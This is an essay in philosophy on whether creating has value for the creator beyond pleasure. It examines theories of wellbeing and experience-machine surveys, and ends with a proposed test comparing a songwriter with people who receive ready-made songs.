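# Does creative activity have value beyond the pleasure it gives?

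## What is being asked when we ask whether creating is good in itself?

Creative activity is the use of one's own thought and skill to make something that is new, at least to its maker. Examples include composing, designing a bridge and finding a new proof. Philosophers who ask about the value of creating are mostly asking about wellbeing, or what makes a life good for the person living it. Some think creating is one of the things that make a life good in this sense. Others think only pleasure does, and that creating matters to the creator as one of many ways to get it. The broader debate over whether anything besides pleasure is good in itself goes back to Plato.

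Suppose a nurse spends a year of evenings writing a song that nobody asked for, then plays it to a few friends. If the year was well spent, its value might lie in the product, which is the finished song; in the process of trying a line, hearing that it is wrong, and finding a better one; in the experience, meaning how all this felt to her; or in the benefit to the friends who liked what they heard. People seldom separate these four because in happy cases they occur together, but one can easily occur without another. She could be miserable all year and still write a fine song, or enjoy the year and write a dull one, and if she never played the song to anyone, it would do nobody else any good.

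In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished ends that are activities from ends that are products of activities. He thought that when an activity has a separate product, the product is by nature better than the activity. That suits his example of shipbuilding, since people build ships to have ships, but it suits the song less well. If the nurse had found the same song in a second-hand songbook in January, she would have had the product without the year of work, yet plenty of people in her place would feel they had missed something. That feeling may be mistaken, but it shows that we can ask whether the process is good in itself separately from whether the song is.

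### Final value, and good for whom

A thing has instrumental value when it is good because of what it leads to, and final value when it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be "it just is", and the thing we are then calling good has value that it does not get from anything else. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things with only instrumental value. Many things have both kinds of value, so listing the useful effects of songwriting does not settle whether it is also good for its own sake.

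"Good in itself" can mean having final value, which is being valuable for its own sake, or something narrower. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate final value from intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties. The distinction matters for creative work because some of what people prize in it lies outside the object, such as who wrote it or whether anyone had written it before. Two songs could match note for note and differ in both respects. The question about creating concerns final value, so facts like these can count.

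It also matters whom the value is for. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but it may not make the world better. A song could make the world better even if its writer lost sleep and friends over it. G. E. Moore (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, argued against Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian hedonist who thought beauty worth producing only where some mind might contemplate it. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and held that it is better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, the song in the drawer makes the world slightly better just by existing, but that doesn't tell us whether writing it was good for the nurse.

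Moore distrusted the phrase "good for me". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, he thought "pleasure is good for me" could mean only that my pleasure is good or that my having it is good. *Well-Being* objects that this assumes what Moore needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. The songwriter is a reason to accept this objection, since we want to be able to say both that her song was worth having and that writing it was bad for her.

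So admiring the song is no argument against hedonism about wellbeing. Crisp (2003) argues in *Hedonism Reconsidered* that one can hold that only pleasure is good for a person and also that there are aesthetic and moral values that have nothing to do with pleasure. The hard part of the question is whether making the song improved the nurse's life, apart from how it felt and what anyone else got from it.

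### Five theories of wellbeing and one song

Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasure is finally good for a person and only pain finally bad. Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of how they feel. On this view, the truth about a person's achievements is irrelevant to their wellbeing unless they learn it. Suppose the nurse heard her melody as a small child and forgot it, and she never learns this. For a hedonist, her year was exactly as good for her as if she had composed the tune herself.

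Crisp adds that a hedonist can put "enjoyable songwriting" on a list of things that are good for people, so long as she says that only the enjoyment makes it good. Crisp also argues that wanting an experience is not enough to make it a pleasure. An artist who finds her work acutely stressful may want the stress because she believes it is valuable, but she enjoys it only if she wants it for how it feels. Without that restriction, a hedonist could call anything a person wanted a pleasure, and hedonism would lose its content.

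According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whatever they feel when they get it. If the nurse wanted to write a tune of her own and unknowingly copied one, her desire went unfulfilled, even if she believed otherwise. Desire theorists can therefore give creating a value beyond pleasure, but only because she wanted to create. If she had wanted just as strongly to count the blades of grass on a lawn (John Rawls's example), a year of counting would have been as good for her. Some desire theorists reply that only the desires of a fully informed person matter, but we can imagine a grass-counter who knows all her options. Another objection is that desire theory reverses the order of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being argues, following Aristotle, that people want to write a great novel because they think it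 worth writing; they do not think it worth writing because it would satisfy their desire. Desire theorists can answer that what makes something good for a person need not be what she has in mind when she wants it.

On an objective list theory, several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Hooker's list has pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not creating as a separate item. A much longer list by the philosopher William Frankena includes self-expression, experiences of achievement, and "adventure and novelty", any of which might cover the song. A list theorist needs to say which one does, because the answer affects how much the song is worth. An easy song is worth little to the nurse as an achievement, but its being easy may not matter at all if it is good for her as self-expression.

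Perfectionists hold that a good life develops and exercises characteristic human capacities. Perfectionism can be treated as a list theory that explains why things like knowledge or achievement belong on the list, namely that they perfect human nature. On this view, the value of creating the song lies in the process, in the year the nurse spent using her imagination, judgement and skill. If the tune had come to her complete while she was waiting for a bus, she would have made little use of those capacities, however good the tune was.

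Both list theorists and perfectionists may have to say that those evenings were good for a woman who hated every one of them. Critics call this élitist. Some defenders accept the charge but reply that an élitist theory can still be true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and the person enjoys or wants it. On that theory, writing the song did the woman no good because she hated it, and counting grass does no good even to someone who enjoys it, because it isn't worthwhile.

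### Wanting to create for its own sake

Hedonism about wellbeing is a claim about what is good, whereas psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain ultimately motivate people. The two are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the opening of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes. He writes there that pleasure and pain point out what we ought to do and also determine what we shall do.

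John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), tried to infer what is valuable from what people desire. He wrote that the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it. He argued that people desire nothing for itself except happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, so happiness alone is desirable as an end. Mill knew that people seem to want other things for themselves, and he explained this by association. Money begins as a means to things we enjoy, but the thought of having it becomes pleasant too, and some people come to want to possess money more than to spend it. Mill says that money has then become part of their happiness. Miller (2019), in *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, suggests a stricter reading, in which the pleasure of knowing that he has the money is what the miser wants for its own sake. By the same reasoning,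 a nurse who says she just wants to write wants the pleasure of knowing that she is writing.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick agreed with Mill that only pleasure is good in itself, but rejected his view that people desire only pleasure. He first pointed out that "pleasant" is ambiguous. If it means whatever attracts the will, then it is a tautology that people desire what is pleasant. If it names a kind of feeling, the claim can be checked, and Sidgwick found that many of his own impulses aimed at something else. Hunger is an impulse towards food, and a person who sits down to a game for the excitement soon wants to win it. Artists at work seemed to him to be absorbed, for the time being, in a desire to realise an "ideal of beauty". He thought the pleasures of making art were intense, but that artists had to forget about them in order to feel them.

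A psychological hedonist can reply that the nurse may want to finish the song only because she thinks, at some level, that finishing will please her. The weakness of this reply is that any motive can be explained this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism points out that someone who favoured a different basic motive could likewise trace everything we do to survival or self-improvement. Sidgwick's description of the artist is more believable.

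A hedonist about wellbeing can grant that the nurse wanted to write the song for its own sake, with no thought of enjoyment, and still hold that the year was good for the nurse exactly to the extent that she enjoyed it. The nurse's motives are evidence against psychological hedonism, but not against hedonism about wellbeing.

### From preference to value, and from pleasure to replaceability

People who think creating is good in itself often infer this from preference, arguing that people would rather create things than merely feel good if given the choice. The best-known version of this argument uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they desire while they float in a tank. People who disagree tend to argue that because creating pleases us, anything that pleased us as much would do as well. Most of the dispute is about these two inferences,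 and neither is valid as it stands.

Moore's objection to Mill also applies to the argument from preference. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "deserving to be desired", so the fact that people want a thing does not show that it deserves to be wanted. Miller defends Mill by pointing to his wording. Mill speaks of "proof" that a thing is visible but only of "evidence" that a thing is desirable, and evidence can be good without being conclusive. If happiness were not desirable, the whole of humanity would have made the same large mistake. This defence supports the value of creating more weakly, since far fewer people want to write songs than want to be happy. Still, if desire is evidence of desirability, and if Sidgwick is right that artists want the work itself, then Mill's own rule counts in favour of creating. Mill could resist this conclusion only by relying on his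 claim that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, which is the weaker half of his case.

But a miser also seems to want money for its own sake, and nobody concludes that coins are good in themselves. Before a preference for creating can count for much, we have to rule out that it formed as his did, when something useful became attractive through long association with its rewards. We also have to know what the preference is for. Someone may choose to write the song because it will cheer up her friends, or because she thinks the world should contain it, and a choice made for those reasons is not evidence about her own wellbeing.

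Hooker has a more careful test than asking people what they would choose. He compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the thing in question, and asks which is better for the person living it. If the fuller life is better, he asks what explains this. In the nurse's case, we would compare her year with one in which she spent the evenings watching television and liked it exactly as much. Hooker applies the test to significant achievement and judges the life with more achievement better. He rejects the rival explanation, that the achievement must have brought extra pleasure or some other good, because people sometimes give up pleasure, friendship and knowledge to achieve things. A convinced hedonist will judge the two lives equally good. The test shows her exactly where she disagrees with Hooker but gives her no independent reason to change her mind.

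The argument from pleasure has a different gap. Everyone agrees that creating often causes pleasure, but so does friendship, and that alone does not make friends interchangeable with whatever else is fun. To conclude that creating is replaceable, one must also assume that pleasure is the only thing about creating that is good for the creator, and that the same pleasure is available elsewhere. Hedonism supplies only the first assumption. The second is a claim about psychology, and Sidgwick gives grounds to doubt it. He describes a man who finds life dull and takes up some scientific work to have an occupation. The work is irksome at first and becomes a pleasure only once he has started to care about the result. If many of the pleasures of creating are like this, nobody can have them without trying to make something.

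Even a hedonist, then, can say that creating is hard to replace. Crisp tests this claim by imagining an angel who offers a soul waiting to be born a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, with seventy-seven years of music, success and field sports. The other is the life of an oyster, which consists of a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath and lasts as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better. Crisp's hedonist answers that quality affects how much we enjoy things. A reader who loves *Pride and Prejudice* may find that no quantity of cold lemonade would make up for losing it, and the same could hold for writing a song. But Crisp then lets the angel alter the soul's desires so that its strongest and lasting desire is for oyster pleasures, and he concedes that the oyster life would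 now be better for it. On this view, Haydn's music was irreplaceable for him only because of what he happened to enjoy.

Rejecting hedonism does not by itself show that creating is irreplaceable either. If the song was good for the nurse because it was a significant achievement, learning to sail across an ocean might have been as good. If it was good because it exercised her judgement and skill, a year of serious chess might have been as good too. Creating could have final value and still be replaceable by other difficult and skilful activities, unless making something new matters in a way they cannot match.

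## Would people give up creating for guaranteed bliss?

The argument from preference depends on the claim that people would rather make things than feel as good as possible. Philosophers long relied on their own reactions to imagined cases to support this claim, but since about 2010 several have put the cases to students, colleagues and paid volunteers. The share who chose a simulated life over a real one has ranged from a tenth to seven eighths, depending on the wording. Hardly any of the cases were about creating.

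### Three offers

Nozick (1974) presents the best-known case in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she was actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose again. While she is in the tank, she believes that everything is really happening. Nobody outside needs her, because other people can plug in too.

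Nozick expected most of us to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, witty or anything else. And we want contact with a reality deeper than one people have made up. The first reason matters most for writing a novel. Someone may want the experience of writing only because she wants to write, in which case the experience alone would not give her what she wanted. Nozick also asked why we want to do the activities rather than merely experience them, but he did not answer the question.

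Nozick added two more machines. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. Together with the experience machine, they could give the nurse of the earlier example the pleasure of a year's songwriting, a songwriter's imagination, and a finished song that cheers up her friends. She would lack only the year of trying lines and throwing them out. Nozick thought we would still be reluctant to use them, because such machines live our lives for us. The result machine is a better test of whether creating matters than the experience machine, because it provides the finished work without the process of making it. Survey researchers nevertheless concentrated on the experience machine.

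When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he offered a lifetime in it and changed the great novel to a great poem. He also described someone who takes pride in his artistic accomplishments while the critics and his friends only pretend to admire them. Few of us would wish that life on our children, however happy it felt. But this artist does make his art, and lacks only the admiration he thinks he has. Our discomfort therefore shows that we care whether our beliefs are true. It doesn't settle whether we also care about making things. In the same discussion, Nozick listed "creating new actuality ourselves" as a kind of contact with reality that we want, and he saw no need to ask about creating separately.

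Crisp describes a different sort of offer, in which an angel lets a soul choose between the life of Haydn and the life of an oyster. The oyster's long, mild pleasure isn't fake, since it doesn't depend on false beliefs about having composed symphonies. The soul also has no life yet, so it has no friends or habits to lose. A preference for Haydn's life is therefore hard to explain by a dislike of illusion or an attachment to what one already has. But Haydn's life includes more than composing. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* he is also cheerful and popular, travels, enjoys field sports, and is honoured in his lifetime. The soul would probably also prefer the life of a popular squire who enjoyed the same sports to the oyster's, even if the squire had no ear for music.

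The third offer comes from a conversation that Yudkowsky (2007) recounts in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that they would be so much better and more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's view.

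The pill comes closer to our question than the tank. Someone who takes it can still live among real people and need not believe anything false. She gives up the work of discovering, or at least her usual reward for it. But scientific discoveries are useful to other people, so a scientist might refuse the pill for their sake rather than her own. Yudkowsky's own reason for refusing was that discovery has its full value only when it is genuine and someone takes joy in it, which makes his view a hybrid theory.

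### How many refuse the machine

Most philosophers side with Nozick. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 1,642 answered the question about the experience machine. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% said they would not enter or leaned that way, 13% said they would or leaned that way, and 10% gave some other answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that they should perhaps have asked whether it is rational to enter. They also left respondents to fill in the details of the machine, so a philosopher could have answered no because she pictured her children growing up without her, not because she thought entering would be bad for her.

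Students answer in much the same way. Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 case to 79 first-year students from philosophy and marketing classes (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Sixty-six chose reality and 13 (16%) chose the machine, with no significant difference between the two classes' students. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 29% favoured plugging in (summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*).

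These majorities do not prove that anything besides experience is good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the case against hedonism is best read as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about more than how their lives feel, supposedly because more than feeling is good for them. On this reading, any other good explanation of the refusals weakens the argument. Researchers have proposed two, that many people may not really accept the story and that many may be reluctant to change the life they have.

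### People who do not accept the story

Philosophers call it imaginative resistance when someone rejects a condition of a thought experiment. For instance, some people refuse the machine because it might break, although it works perfectly by stipulation. Weijers asked the students to explain their choices and attributed 34% of the refusals to imaginative resistance. He attributed another 10% to what he called overactive imagination, in which people add frightening details not in the story. Some students wrote that they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside.

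Weijers classified students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as overimaginative, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. The results also weaken Nozick's case less than they seem to. Excluding every refusal of both kinds leaves about 37 of the 66, against 13 students who chose the machine. Refusals still outnumber acceptances by nearly three to one, even though this count keeps any of the 13 who may also have misread the story.

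Training in philosophy does little to help people imagine the case or judge it consistently. Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with laypeople and found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. For example, one philosopher explained that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers also changed their answers from one version of the case to another, and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. The 77% in the PhilPapers survey should therefore not be given extra weight just because it comes from professional philosophers.

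Creative examples are hard to imagine for a reason of their own. Christopher Belshaw (2014) points out that most of us know we are nothing special, so we would find it odd to suddenly rival Proust as a novelist. To make the experience convincing, the machine would have to remove or alter many memories, and Belshaw doubts that the person in the tank would still be the one who agreed to get in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as another case of imaginative resistance, because the thought experiment implies that the person survives. That may be right, but Belshaw's point still gives us reason to expect that some people who turn down a lifetime of imaginary masterpieces cannot picture it happening to them.

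### Keeping the life one has

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, links it to the finding that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equivalent gain. In one experiment, researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then let them swap at no cost. Only about 10% swapped, although random assignment should have given roughly half of them the item they liked less. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60% of those with an expensive, reliable supply preferred to keep it, as did around 60% of those with a cheap, unreliable one. Only 6% of each group preferred what the other group had.

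Nozick asks people to trade the only life they know for one they have never tried, so status quo bias could explain many refusals. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to check for this bias by making the other option the status quo. Felipe De Brigard applied it to the experience machine in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told participants that they had been in a machine all along. Part of his wording appears in *a response to experience machine* (2022): "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay in the machine, with their memory of the conversation removed, or go back to their real lives.

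The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results, which came from undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. When De Brigard told them nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it. That fell to 13% when he said they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and was 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. In another version, he added that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. People sometimes quote the 13% as the general result of reversing the case, but it applies only to the prison version.

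The Monaco version is the only one in which De Brigard offered anyone a creative life, and half the students turned it down. They also turned down a great deal of money and, presumably, a pleasanter life than a student's. Students who cared only about reality would have gone to Monaco, as would most of those who cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that attachment to the status quo held half of them back. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds aversion to risk.

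De Brigard's evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because each group had 24 students, so each student counts for about four percentage points. Rowland (2017) also points out, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, that reversing the case makes the machine the familiar option, so the bias remains but now favours the machine.

It also isn't obvious that the students were irrational, since leaving the machine meant losing every friend they had. Basil Smith (2011) raised this objection and ran his own version with a more varied group of people in two countries. He stressed that anyone who returned to reality would have to start life afresh, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. Weijers accepts that it may be rational to prefer the relationships one already has, and thinks this helps hedonists because those relationships are inside a machine. But someone who would turn down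 a more pleasant life to keep her friends, or to finish a half-written song, is not acting as if only pleasure mattered.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers looked for a version in which neither option was the familiar one. He told participants about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching back and forth without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. Participants had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. About 55% said he should choose the machine. (Rowland gives the size of this group as 82, but Weijers's own notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.)

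Only part of the change from 16% to 55% comes from dealing with the status quo. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) divides the gap of about 40 points into three parts. Reducing the distractions in Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between reality and the machine for another 12. Only the equal division deals with the status quo directly, but people may also be less attached to the way things are when the life belongs to someone else. Status quo bias therefore explains between 12 and 24 points of the difference.

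Weijers then tested how much of that depends on relationships. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, to consider a permanent place in a machine that serves one person at a time. It would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people but no contact with anyone real. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. For another 101 people, the scenario added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way. In this group, 68% said they should accept. Weijers takes this to show that reality is about half as valuable to people without the relationships they have in it.

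Another reading is that people expected to be lonely, and a hedonist can count loneliness as pain. On either reading, many people who refuse the ordinary machine seem to be thinking of their families. If a songwriter refuses it for that reason, her refusal doesn't show that she values songwriting.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

Even if a small majority would put Boris in the machine, it does not follow that a small majority are hedonists. Rowland describes "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism", the view that things other than pleasure are good for us in themselves, but pleasure counts for more. On this view, a very pleasant life in a machine can be better than a much less pleasant one in reality. If someone is alone, achieves nothing, and can escape a life of nothing but pain only by plugging in, we can think that she should plug in and also that she loses something by it. Similarly,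 someone who would give up songwriting to be rid of constant pain may still think that songwriting is good in itself.

De Brigard's own results fit this view. Eighty-seven per cent preferred the machine to prison, but only 50% preferred it to Monaco, as expected if people were weighing pleasure against something else. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that people's answers are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs, and do not directly show what they think is valuable.

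Crisp avoids the trade-off in *Hedonism Reconsidered* by comparing two equally pleasant lives. P writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, kind and witty. Q has been in an experience machine since birth and has experiences that feel exactly like P's. A hedonist has to say that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp, who defends hedonism, admits that most of us will recoil from this.

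Rowland tested a similar comparison on 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In this version of Boris's story, half of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in reality and half in the machine, and his future would be equally long and happy in either. Seventy-three people, or 90%, said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

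Rowland offered only two answers, so hedonists could not say, as they should, that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake "severely undermines" the study. Stevenson makes a milder complaint about the earlier surveys, which also had no option for people who did not know or found the choice difficult.

Rowland anticipated the objection in a footnote. Participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. Most of the others explained why reality matters in itself. Truly indifferent people would also have ticked the two boxes about equally often, but the split was 73 to 8. This is a good answer, and the encyclopedia's verdict is too harsh. A third box for indifference would have been better, since some people will invent a reason when made to explain a choice,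 but it is hard to believe that more than half the sample would have ticked it.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a more troublesome objection, the "freebie problem". If two lives are equally pleasant and one also contains something that might be good, choosing that one sacrifices no pleasure. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, in case she is wrong. So Rowland's 90% could include many people who think reality probably has no value. The participants' written explanations count against this, because most said that reality matters, not that they chose it as a precaution. But the size of the majority doesn't show how much reality matters to them, because someone who would give up half her happiness for it would give the same answer as someone who would give up only five minutes' worth.

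Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that we unwittingly bring moral judgements into such comparisons. P's discoveries help other people and Q's imaginary ones do not, so we may admire P's life more and mistake that admiration for a judgement that the life was better for P. This concern is especially strong for creative work, since a great novel benefits its readers.

### What the surveys leave out

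None of these questions is about creating. In both of the Boris studies, participants read that life in the machine felt as if it contained decisions and striving, "although you didn't really do these things". Choosing the machine for Boris therefore meant choosing both an unreal world and a life in which he does nothing. The 73 people who chose reality may have wanted him to have real surroundings, real friends or real achievements. Most of their explanations were about reality, but Rowland did not offer them a choice that separated living in the real world from doing things.

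When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people found a pill more familiar and, more importantly, that it leaves a person's contact with the world largely intact, changing how she feels about her surroundings without replacing them. The 53% may not support Stock's view, because Stock's pill was meant to replace creative work. A woman who takes Hindriks and Douven's pill can still write songs in the evenings, and may enjoy it more than before.

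A person in a simulated world can still create some things. A poem consists of words in a certain order, so if she spends a week choosing and revising the words, she has written a poem, even if the desk and paper were illusions. The same is true of a melody or a proof, but not of a bridge, which has to carry real traffic. De Brigard uses Second Life, an online virtual world, as an example of people finding fulfilment in simulated experiences. But a person who designs a house there has really designed something, so her fulfilment isn't evidence that she could do without creating.

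A person in Nozick's tank cannot create because her experiences are chosen in advance. If she seems to be writing a great novel, she is going through an episode that she picked from a library before she got in. If the episode contains the actual sentences of a great novel, someone else must have written them. Otherwise, it contains only a vague sense of brilliance, as dreams sometimes do. The optional random device that Nozick added in 1989 would bring in surprises, but it would not let her choose anything. Nozick remarked that a person on the machine would not seem to make any choices.

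With these two matters separated, there are four kinds of life to compare:

| | She finds the words herself | The words come to her ready-made, with the feeling of having found them |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary world** | A poet at her desk | A poet at her desk with a device in her brain that supplies the lines |
| **Simulated world** | A poet in a simulation that responds to what she decides | A person in Nozick's tank |

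The Boris studies compare the poet at her desk with the person in the tank, who differ in both respects. To learn about creating, we would have to compare two lives in the same row.

Weijers came close to doing this by accident. In 2011, before the survey with the 55% result, he ran a version of the Boris story in which people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions" and faced tough situations. Of 124 students, 75 (60%) chose the machine. He later changed the wording so that people in the machine only seemed to do these things, and 55% chose it. If people cared a great deal about doing things, support should have fallen much more. But a difference of five or six points could easily be chance in groups of this size. The two groups also answered a year apart, the change was a single clause in a long story, and Boris didn't make anything in either version.

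### A test of creating

A better test would keep everything else the same and vary only who does the creating. Suppose we tell people about three women, all now dead, who had the same friends, jobs and health and got the same amount of pleasure from life. Each had a drawer full of songs that nobody else ever heard. Ruth wrote hers. A device put finished songs into Ines's mind, along with the feeling of having thought of them, and she never found out. Joan got her songs from the same kind of device but knew where they came from, and took a pill that made her as happy with them as Ruth was with hers.

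Contact with reality in general cannot explain a preference for Ruth's life, because all three women lived in the ordinary world. Benefit to others cannot explain it either, because nobody heard the songs. Ruth's life might seem better than Ines's only because Ines was deceived, so the test also needs Joan, who had no false beliefs about her songs. If people judge that Ruth's life was better for her than Joan's was for Joan, they value something in the writing itself. Setting the same three stories in a responsive simulation would show whether that judgement depends on physical surroundings.

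Participants could rate each life from 1 to 10 according to how good it was for the person who lived it, as Weijers and Nicholls propose. A hedonist can then give two lives the same score. Choosing people whose lives are over and very different from the reader's own also reduces the influence of the status quo. To deal with the freebie problem, we could make Joan's life happier in stages, with a new group of participants at each stage, and see when her ratings overtake Ruth's. If a slight increase is enough, the preference for writing was little more than a precaution. If Joan has to be far happier than Ruth, people think writing the songs was worth a lot to Ruth.

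It would help to add one more woman, Clara, who spends the same evenings learning to play very hard pieces by other people, with as much effort and pleasure as Ruth. If people rate her life as highly as Ruth's, they value the difficulty or the skill, and making something new adds nothing. If they rate all four women's lives the same, they lack the preference that the argument from preference depends on.

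## Can a hedonist explain the preference away?

Suppose someone ran the test with Ruth and Joan, and most people judged Ruth's life better because she wrote her songs herself, although Joan got just as much pleasure from songs a device gave her. A hedonist could grant that this preference is sincere and survives reflection, but argue that people would have it even if writing songs were good for them only as a source of pleasure.

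### From wanting a thing to its being good

The shortest argument against the hedonist is that most people want to create for its own sake, so creating has final value for them. This is invalid for the reason Moore gave against Mill, that a thing can be desired without being desirable. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks the ambiguity of "matters" obscures the gap in Nozick's version. In one sense, a thing matters to people if they care about it, as they may care whether it rains today. In another, it matters if having it makes their lives go better. Nozick's case shows at most that people care about more than experience, and it takes a further argument to show that more than experience is good for them.

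We might add the premise that whatever nearly everyone wants for its own sake is good for them. Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have put a chemical in cigarettes that makes almost everybody crave them. The smokers don't enjoy smoking and want it only for its own sake. When doctors offer them a cure, the smokers refuse it because they no longer care about anything except smoking. Given the premise, we would have to say that smoking is good for these people and that nothing else is. So even what nearly everyone wants for its own sake can be a bad guide to what is good.

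A fallible guide may still be some use, so the argument is better put as an inference to the best explanation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for the experience machine. For creating, it would go like this:

1. Many people want to create for its own sake, even when they could have the same pleasure without creating.
2. If creating had final value for people, and people could often recognise what is good for them, that would explain why they want it.
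3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So creating probably has final value for people.

There is little evidence for the first premise, since hardly any survey has asked about creating. Hedonists mostly don't press that point and attack the third premise instead. When a stick looks bent in water, we don't conclude that it is bent, because refraction would make a straight stick look the same. Hedonists need a similar explanation of why creating would seem good in itself whether or not it was. The explanation has to account for people's preference for doing the work themselves and not just owning the results. If it also implied that pleasure seems good in the same misleading way, hedonists would lose their own evidence that pleasure is good.

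Silverstein first suggests that the preference may not be about wellbeing. A life in the tank is unattractive and leaves many human capacities unused. Perhaps we notice these faults and mistake them for harm to the person. The philosopher James Griffin denied making this mistake. He said he wanted contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would make it nobler or more beautiful. Silverstein answers that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that people cannot easily tell such judgements apart. This difficulty is a reason to trust the preference less, but it isn't evidence that Griffin was confused.

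### Enjoyable work and the paradox of hedonism

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp offers hedonists seven ways to respond to people who think that P, who writes a great novel, has a better life than Q, whose machine replays P's experiences. (The seventh, about a novelist who enjoys nothing, concerns whether pleasure is necessary and not whether it is enough.)

He first points out that people usually enjoy the things Nozick says they want besides experience. Writing a novel can be a great pleasure, and so can looking back on it. In *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, Crisp adds that hedonists would have more to worry about if people thought that something unconnected with enjoyment was good for them.

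This can't explain why anyone prefers P's life to Q's, since Q has all of P's enjoyments, and Crisp admits that hedonists need to say more. It also leaves open whether the value of creative activity depends on the pleasure or the other way round. If the nurse learned that she had remembered her tune from childhood rather than composed it, she would be less proud of it, though the tune would be the same. Part of her pleasure seems to come from believing that she did something worth doing. A hedonist can call that belief a pleasant mistake, but must then explain how so many people came to make it.

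Crisp's next reply uses the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things. Sidgwick's artists, who had to forget the pleasures of art to feel them, are an example. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, treats the paradox as a practical problem for people who want pleasure that does not damage hedonism as a theory. Crisp goes further and uses the paradox to defend hedonism. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, support rules against lying and killing because they think people do more good by following such rules than by calculating each time. Similarly, a hedonist can advise people to value novels and discoveries for their own sake, because they will enjoy their lives more if they do.

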